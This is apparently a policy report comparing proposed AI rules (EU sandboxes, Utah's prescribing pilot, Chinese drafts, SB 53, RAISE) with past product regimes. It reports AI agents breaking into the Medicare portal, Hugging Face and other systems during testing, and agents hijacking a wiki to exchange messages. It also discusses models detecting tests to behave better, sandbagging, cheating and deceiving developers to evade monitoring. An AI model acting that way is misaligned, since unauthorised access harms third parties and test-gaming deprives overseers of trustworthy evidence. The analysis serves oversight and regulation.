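The known damage was small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed non-public files, but that OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records or deleted data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). It was luck that the delay did little harm, because nothing in the timeline suggests that OpenAI would have noticed a more damaging intrusion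 any sooner.

The breach also happened without a release. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access "during internal training and evaluation". A rule that applied only when a model went on sale, whether it allowed sale by default or required prior approval, would not have covered the breach. In that respect, the case is more like DuPont's pollution of the land around its plant than the sale of a non-stick pan.

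### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In the second recent case, people used AI deliberately. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November 2026, describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software built for authorised security tests, in which a company hires specialists to look for weaknesses in its own systems. They combined it with cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to hosted models, which run on the developer's computers.

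This case combines three of the four routes. The software got more capability out of the models, criminals found a use that its makers had not intended, and the damage came from the volume of attacks. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses was new, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations had lived with many of them for years because few attackers had time to look for them. Once searching took little time, forgotten flaws went from a small risk to a large one. Some attacks caused downtime and others left intruders inside a network, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

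In June, about three months before the attacks began to rise, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". As with CFCs, people who understood the mechanism could foresee the harm before anyone had measured it.

The harm still took time to notice. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found software flaws. Three weeks later the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so it had begun five to nine weeks before the launch. Officials may have missed it because they were looking for attacks on the newly found flaws, while the attackers were using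 old ones.

| | Medicare breach | AI-assisted attacks in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Internal; date unknown | Unknown |
| First credible warning | 24 July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident | June 2026, by the Five Eyes |
| Harm | 19 June 2026 | Rise since September 2026 |
| First binding measure | No dedicated AI safety law by 1 December 2026; government plans one for 2027 | Advice in November; hacking was already illegal |
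| Control | Portal repairs under way by 14 September; wider problem open | Not yet |
| Reversible? | Files read cannot be unread | Systems mostly, stolen data not |

In Australia, the response lag had lasted more than four months by the start of December, long enough for the time horizon METR measures to double. OpenAI strengthened its internal measures and apologised to parliament, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, but a company can reverse voluntary measures. In Britain, a new prohibition would add little because the attacks are already crimes. Control depends mainly on thousands of organisations repairing their systems, and the NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

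The evidence for the British rise is incomplete. The NCSC gave no count of these attacks and no total to compare them with, so outsiders can't tell whether "marked" means 20% more or ten times as many. Some of the attackers would also have broken in without AI. The agency's judgement is more credible because it sees incidents in many sectors and says the current tools are so noisy that they are easy to detect. It also warns that quieter tools may follow, so a later fall in detected attacks might not mean there were fewer attacks.

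AI also helps defenders. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand security weaknesses in one month. But a fix doesn't protect anyone until organisations install it. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term.

### What is harder than in the earlier cases

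An orthopaedic registry monitored hips and a banking regulator monitored lenders, but one AI model may serve hospitals, banks, schools and software companies. Evidence of a single fault can therefore be spread over several regulators. Each might see a handful of odd cases and regard them as local mistakes, as surgeons did with failed ASR hips. The fault is also difficult to trace if the company that sells the final product doesn't say which model or version it uses.

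Another difference is that tests may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave better. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent. They ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road because engineers had written software for that purpose, whereas an AI model could acquire such behaviour in training without anybody intending it.

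The effect on a clean test record is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model detects a share s of tests and always behaves well in those. After n test runs without misconduct, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misconduct in ordinary use is no longer 3/n but

3 / (n × (1 − s))

With 10,000 runs and s = 0.9, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the model detects every test, there is no bound, however many tests the developer runs. Nobody knows s exactly, so the true bound is also uncertain.

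Testers can also look for such behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. Cheating distorts a test in the opposite direction from underperformance, because it can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. The check is useful only as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

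Open-weight models raise the hardest problem because the publisher can't delete the copies other people have made, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. These models therefore fail one of the five conditions for correcting later, which is that the product can be recalled. Nobody can count how often people use private copies either, so the data on harm won't show how often use leads to harm. PFAS are the nearest precedent, since they too stayed in circulation after their makers stopped selling them.

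Publishing a model's weights has benefits that a recall power would put at risk. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and may find faults that its developer missed, and a hospital can run one without sending patient data to another company. For a model with modest abilities, these benefits may easily outweigh the risk of publishing it. But the publisher has to decide once, using the evidence available at release, and elicitation may keep adding to what the model can do afterwards.

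### What is easier

Hosted models are easier to correct than almost any product in the earlier cases. When a developer changes a hosted model, every customer gets the new version, and the developer can stop serving a dangerous model within hours. By contrast, tens of thousands of patients still had DePuy's ASR hip in their bodies when the company withdrew it.

OpenAI's flattering update shows how quickly a developer can control a fault after release. The company released the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted less than a week. But the fault was embarrassing and appeared quickly, and users complained loudly. A slow or hidden harm would not have produced such an outcry.

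A developer can also log how people use a hosted model. It can then count both the harmful incidents it detects and the total uses, which the FDA could not do for ephedra. But the logs help only if someone examines them. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach from the first day but took up to 54 days to find the breach in them. The logs also belong to the company, as DuPont's files on PFOA did, and contain private conversations that customers may not want anyone to inspect.

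Users can resist the withdrawal of a model even when it is technically simple. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after users attached to it complained. Businesses that have built products on a model have stronger reasons to object. This is the difficulty of control that Collingridge described, and it grows as more people depend on the model. Withdrawal also can't undo earlier harm, such as the harm from a bad medical decision that somebody based on the model's advice.

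Finally, people who lose access to a hosted model may switch to a different model. If a comparable open-weight model is already available, a determined attacker loses very little. If open-weight models are six months behind, withdrawing a dangerous ability from hosted models gives defenders about six months to prepare, provided that every developer with a comparable hosted model does the same and nobody illegally resells access to those models.

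## Which rules for AI would meet the conditions that past regimes reveal?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but somebody first has to notice the harm and trace it to the model, and the developer may not want to act. By December 2026, the European Union, California and Utah had rules in force that deal with parts of this problem, and New York's were due to start in January 2027. Chinese scholars had drafted two AI laws built around lists. The five conditions for correcting later (outcome data with a denominator, traceability, power to act, speed and reversibility) help show what each of these rules and drafts could achieve.

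### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox for AI, originally by 2 August 2026. Nine days before that deadline, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

The amendment also postponed the rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to unfinished technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of them by October 2026. At the current rate, the time horizons that METR measures will grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay.

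In an EU sandbox, the developer and the authority agree on a plan and test the system for a limited time before it goes on sale, sometimes with real users. The authority can stop the test if nobody can reduce a significant risk. A developer that follows the plan in good faith faces no administrative fines but remains liable for damage to third parties. Each authority must report every year on results and incidents and publish at least an abstract. The report on an individual test stays confidential unless both sides agree to release it.

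Few developers may want to join a regulatory sandbox. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that participation is voluntary, the sandbox can't relax legal rules, and completing it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, think authorities may temporarily excuse a developer from duties such as documentation, but Article 57 mentions only relief from fines. Developers can usually skip the sandbox because the Act relies on conformity assessments and doesn't require a public authority to authorise high-risk systems. Ahern also warns that developers may look for the most lenient national sandbox.

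Allen's objection about sponsorship applies especially strongly here. Article 57 requires the authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union", and an official with that objective may hesitate to stop a promising test. The same article also creates something close to the alternative Allen prefers, a single website where developers can ask for non-binding guidance.

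American proposals would relax more rules. The federal government's AI Action Plan of 2025 favours sandboxes overseen by agencies such as the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Buscemi and colleagues. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. Ten years is too long for a trial, and Canada's experience with crypto platforms suggests that temporary terms tend to stay in place.

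### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has a better design for a narrow product. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physician oversight loosens in stages, and the rule of three gives the most that a clean record could prove at each stage.

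| Stage | Physician's role | 95% upper bound on the error rate if the physician finds none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | 0.3% after a year, if the sample is 20 a week |

The pilot meets most of the five conditions. Utah knows which AI wrote each prescription and how many patients received one, and a patient can stop using a cream. The physician counts errors directly rather than waiting for injuries. The permanent weekly sample also matters, because a software update could make a good system worse. If an update raised the error rate to 2%, a physician who checked 20 prescriptions a week would have about a one in three chance of seeing an error each week and would find the first one after three weeks on average.

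The weak point is that review loosens as the number of patients grows. If the first 500 patients arrived within a few weeks, most would still be early in their treatment when the checks became less frequent. Physicians also recognise only errors in individual prescriptions. If the permitted treatments include antibiotic creams, easier access could encourage resistant bacteria, a harm no reviewer would see in a patient's file.

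### Why one sandbox can't cover a general-purpose model

Nolla's AI has one task, and a physician can recognize its mistakes. People use a general-purpose model for many tasks, and Buscemi and colleagues observe that different fields need different measures, thresholds and methods. If a model had 200 distinct uses and a regulator wanted a 0.6% upper bound on the rate of harm in each, a test with 500 customers per use would need 100,000 customers. It would still provide no evidence about any other use. Time horizons would also roughly triple during a six-month test, so the results might describe a model that the developer had already replaced.

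The amended AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, open its own sandbox for some systems, mainly those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. Even there, testing happens before the system goes on sale and follows a plan, which can't include uses nobody has thought of. The FCA's live testing of AI in Britain avoids this problem by limiting each test to a particular application at a particular financial firm. A regulator can learn a lot about a bank's chatbot this way, but little about what other customers do with the underlying model.

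### The Chinese drafts and their lists

Lists are meant to avoid the need to test every use of AI by sorting AI into categories. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), available in translation from DigiChina, is a proposal by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, not a government bill. Under it, developers would need a permit to develop or provide any AI on a negative list, and would only have to file information about everything else.

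A new national AI office would lead work on the list and update it "periodically", but the draft sets no interval for updates and no standard of evidence. The office would have to consider how important the AI is and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally. These are sensible security criteria, but they don't cover a product that harms people while working as intended, as ephedra did, or an agent that breaks into a computer without any outsider's help.

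How fast the office updated the list would matter most. An activity that emerged between the last two editions of China's market-access list waited about 18 months on average for the next edition. At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. The draft has no procedure for provisional listing, which could avoid this delay. The office could add an activity as soon as it received a credible warning, then remove it after six months unless better evidence had arrived.

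The permits themselves would be quicker. The office would have 10 working days for a first check and 45 days for the decision, plus 10 more in difficult cases, or about ten weeks altogether. The holder would have to apply again if a technical improvement, a new setting or a new group of users changed the risk. This rule deals directly with abilities that appear after release. Its weakness is that the holder would normally be the first to judge whether the risk had changed, and would face another ten weeks of review if it decided that it had.

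The draft is strongest on tracing harm. A company that offers an AI service would have to tell the model's developer about a security incident. If the developer found that the fault arose in its own work, it would have to warn every other company offering the model and suspend the product until it had fixed the problem. A hospital or bank would not have to work out on its own that its odd case belonged to a wider pattern. The AI office could suspend a permit after a major incident or repeated smaller ones, and revoke it if the trouble continued.

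A second group of scholars dropped the negative list a year later. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a class of "critical AI" that includes AI in vital infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size or use. Providers of critical AI would register, developers and providers would assess its risks at least once a year, and officials would carry out random inspections. Other AI would need a licence only where another law required one.

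Counting use as a criterion is an improvement, because a model could enter the class just by becoming popular. That would bring closer supervision when exposure was rising fastest. Several ministries would set the standards for their own fields and adjust them "dynamically", with advice from an expert committee and with incident reports and inspection results to work from. But a provider would not have to register until it received an official notice, and would then have seven working days to do so. The ministry would therefore have to find the model first, and the draft sets no deadline for that.

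American lawmakers have had the same problem with fixed thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, according to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill.

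### Duties to report incidents

Reporting duties need no list of uses, because harm triggers them. The AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

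A voluntary Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The law firm Freshfields reports similar limits of two, ten and fifteen days for high-risk systems.

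California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Large developers of the most advanced models |
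| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the recipient halt use? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

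California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger to more than 50 lives or $1 billion of property. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably would not have qualified, because it injured nobody. Regulators will therefore receive reports of disasters and a few near-disasters, but not of the frequent small failures they would need to calculate a rate. The first public summary of the reports is due in 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

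A shorter deadline would have helped in the Medicare case if the incident had counted as reportable. OpenAI told the Australian agency at least four weeks after it had a record of the breach. The report would have been due two weeks earlier under a 15-day limit, and almost four weeks earlier under New York's 72-hour limit. But the report would have gone to an official in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, and none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. They also don't require developers to report total use alongside their incidents, so regulators will know the number of failures but not the failure rate.

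### The first months of enforcement in Europe

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safety measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office can make its strongest demands when it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk. The 2026 amendments added on-site inspections, binding commitments and recurring penalties to the office's powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

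The AI Office first used these powers after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organisations without permission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced these requests on 9 October, less than ten weeks after the powers began. That is fast compared with the earlier cases, but a request for information restricts nothing, so it does not end the response lag.

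It is also unclear whether the law covers what happened. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. Lawyers say the Act therefore does not cover the companies' internal tests, while Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the question as open. The exemption does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches other people's computers is arguably operating in those conditions, whether or not its developer meant it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

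Another case shows the problem with a vague deadline. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and exchanged messages on it. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the European Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company reported on time.

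The Commission describes informal dialogue with developers as its "first tool of choice". Australia's medical regulator took a similar approach to the ASR hip, which came off the market fairly quickly but with a misleading explanation. Dialogue also suits a small staff, and the unit that uses the new powers has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

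The law firm WSGR confirms that the maximum European fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, 3% is about eleven days of total revenue. DuPont's settlement over its unreported PFOA data equaled about six days of revenue from that one chemical, so the European maximum is a much stronger threat. California's maximum of $1 million is a weaker one, because a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, the level above which SB 53 adds further duties, earns that much in less than a day.

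### How the rules compare

The ratings below are judgements, and for the rules that have barely started they concern the design and not the results.

| Rule | Data with a denominator | Traceable | Power to act | Faster than spread | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | During the test | Yes | During the test | Untested | Mostly |
| Utah prescribing pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Mostly |
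| Chinese draft of 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the list | Hosted models only |
| Chinese draft of 2024 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Depends on officials | Hosted models only |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | No | Partly | Yes | Untested | Hosted models only |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | Partly | No | Untested | Hosted models only |

The rules that rate best cover the narrowest product. Rules for general-purpose models are weakest on outcome data, which several current proposals try to supply.

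### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can make a new model available to a small group first and expand only if nothing goes wrong. By the rule of three, n users without a case of harm put an upper bound of 3/n on its rate. If the next stage has g times as many users, the number of people harmed in it should on average be no more than

g × n × 3/n = 3g

The bound on victims depends on how many times larger each step makes the user base, not on how many users the model starts with. With tenfold steps, the bound is 30 victims whether the model goes from 100 users to 1,000 or from one million to ten million. If a developer goes straight from 1,000 testers to 100 million users, a 100,000-fold step, the bound is 300,000 victims.

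If only a share r of cases are detected and only a share F appear before the next stage begins, the bound rises to 3g/(r × F). If one case in ten is detected, half appear in time, and each stage is ten times larger than the last (g = 10), up to 600 people could be harmed per stage. As with a sandbox test, harms that take longer than a stage to appear would be missed. But if a harm depends on scale, a regulator would at least see it begin before everyone had the model.

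American law does not require such stages. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, and Winter and Bullock think a developer could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

Thierer would reply that caps delay both the benefits and the discovery of faults, since engineers learn from use. Caps do cause delay, but it is limited. Five tenfold steps take a model from 1,000 users to 100 million, so at a month each they delay full release by five months, and engineers can learn from early users in the meantime. Competition is a more serious obstacle. At the present rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.6 in five months, so a developer that expanded slowly might lose its customers to a rival that did not. Developers are therefore likely to shorten voluntary stages, and a regulator would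 have to apply the same schedule to everyone.

### An outcome registry for AI

Australia's hip registry worked because hospitals recorded the exact implant and an event that was easy to recognise. An AI registry could do the same for selected events, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission or a physician correcting an AI's prescription. Developers would report the model version and total use each month.

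Suppose that version A of a model caused 12 break-ins during 40 million hours of work by agents, and version B caused nine during 10 million hours. Version A caused more break-ins, but its rate is 0.3 per million hours and B's is 0.9. At A's rate, B would be expected to cause three break-ins, and would cause nine or more by chance only about once in 260 times. Incident counts alone would make the wrong version look more dangerous, as with the BHR and ASR hips.

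Many AI harms, such as bad advice, involve no event as clear as a second hip operation, so a registry might draw attention to whatever was easy to count. Allen's point about volunteers applies too, because companies that expected poor figures would stay out unless the law made them join. Developers would be counting their own failures, so someone would have to audit their logs at random. The auditors could protect customers' privacy by working from samples with the names removed, as in Utah's reviews of legal services.

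Even an incomplete registry would help, because nobody outside the companies can tell whether the agents of autumn 2026 misbehave more or less often per hour than those of the spring.

### Standing powers to suspend

Data alone did not remove the ASR hip from Australian hospitals, so a regulator also needs the power to act on the data. The EU has this power over general-purpose models, but American regulators mostly do not. The ephedra case suggests that the standard of proof matters as much as the power. A regulator could be allowed to suspend a model, or one of its features, for 30 days on credible evidence. The suspension would then lapse unless the regulator proved its case. For hosted models, the order could be narrow, such as requiring a developer to switch off an agent's internet access while the rest of the service keeps running for hospitals and schools.

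The best objection to emergency powers is that governments may abuse them. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to be using such powers to punish Anthropic for a lawful position in contract negotiations. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, although they accept that a government might need to act just as quickly in a real emergency.

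Courts can reduce this danger by reviewing suspensions quickly, and legislators can limit the grounds for suspension to specified harms. These measures can't remove the danger, because a government that wants to hurt a company may do so with a 30-day suspension before any judge rules. The suspension power also doesn't affect copies of open-weight models.

### Leaving it to the courts

Supporters of the permissive default would rather rely on liability, since judges can wait until the harm is known and don't have to predict it. The incentive depends on how many victims succeed. If a product does damage H and a share p of it leads to successful claims, the company pays

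p × H

If a company has only a 10% chance of having to pay for the damage it causes (p = 0.1), it would expect to save money by skipping a $20 million precaution that prevents $100 million of damage, because its expected liability for that damage is only $10 million. Courts could restore the incentive to take the precaution by multiplying each award by 1/p, here ten, but they would have to know p, and many legal systems allow compensation only for the actual loss.

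Victims of a late harm are especially unlikely to win a claim. Someone rejected for a job by an automated system may never learn which model made the decision. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but claimants still have to connect their injury with a product. Liability also falls short in a very large disaster, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A company worth $1 billion can pay for at most a tenth of $10 billion in damage.

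Liability also remains valuable because lawsuits can force companies to disclose evidence. Wilbur Tennant's lawsuit made DuPont hand over files that no regulator had obtained. An outcome registry would strengthen liability by giving claimants evidence that a model had an unusually high failure rate.

### Prior approval for the most capable models

Some critics want an authority to examine the most capable models before release. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill for a federal evaluation programme, but Winter and Bullock report that it has been treated as having no serious chance of passing.

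Prior approval has the best case where a developer wants to publish a model's weights. In the earlier two-period example, permitting first was worth −4 when nobody could withdraw the product or repair the damage, while prior approval was worth 3. That second figure assumed that tests catch half of all harmful products. If they catch only one in ten, approval is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × (10 − 60) = −1

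Approving products on the basis of poor tests is still better than permitting first, but worse than never releasing them. An authority with poor tests would have to refuse every application or accept a loss on average. Tests of general-purpose models may well be poor, because a model may detect that it is being tested and because users add abilities later.

Thierer's objection that licensing prevents useful experiments is weaker for open weights than for hosted models, because he accepts strict controls where harm could be irreversible, as it could be with open weights. Such controls would burden outside researchers and hospitals that need to keep data on their own computers, so the threshold should exclude models that add little to what is already available.

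Winter and Bullock object that research would continue in authoritarian states. The problem is immediate for weights, because an American licence would do little if a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model a few months later. The licence would give defenders those months, which would help only if they used them to repair their systems. Approval at release would also miss incidents like those of summer 2026, which happened inside the companies. To cover those, an authority would have to set conditions for internal testing, such as proof that an agent can't reach the open internet.

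### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock themselves propose avoiding most restrictions for now. They think that AI may transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, and that governments will need years to build the institutions to respond. They therefore want governments to spend heavily on the ability to regulate and postpone deciding what to regulate, an approach they call radical optionality.

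Their list includes mandatory reports to government, audits, protection for employees who reveal dangers, better security against model theft, higher pay for experts, and a larger role for the US government's AI testing centre. Most of these measures place small burdens on companies. They estimate that an abandoned US rule would have required about five developers to email the government every few months. They also oppose blocking state laws such as SB 53 before Congress replaces them.

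One argument against Thierer is that people who want no new rules usually assume AI will not become very powerful. Few would leave nuclear weapons to the market, so a technology of comparable military importance will eventually need some regulation. A government that has prepared for this would do less damage than one that regulates in a panic. The argument is persuasive about military uses, but it doesn't show that an everyday product such as a homework assistant needs a new law.

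The proposal's reports, audits and expert staff would help with an important problem in past regimes, which was that regulators lacked information. China's banking regulator knew too little about P2P lending to act early, and the EPA could not demand evidence until it already had some. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify almost any spending. That argument supports every measure on the list equally, so it can't help a government choose between them. By their own account, skilled people are often the scarce resource, and both American and European agencies struggle to recruit them.

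They take seriously the worry that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them, and answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Late harm raises the opposite worry, that regulators will act too late. Their approach postpones restrictions until the need for regulation is clear, but with PFAS that point came after decades of exposure. Even regulators who know about a harm and have the power to stop it may delay, as China's did over cryptocurrency mining.

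Winter and Bullock mention one remedy, a conditional rule that takes effect when a specified event occurs. A legislature could decide that a developer whose agents break into outside systems twice within 90 days must cut off internet access during internal tests until an auditor has checked its safeguards. OpenAI would have met that condition by 12 August 2026, when it had records of both the Medicare and the Hugging Face breaches, and nobody would have had to debate whether the evidence was strong enough. But the legislature has to name the event in advance, which is easy for break-ins and much harder for a slow harm that nobody has yet thought to measure.
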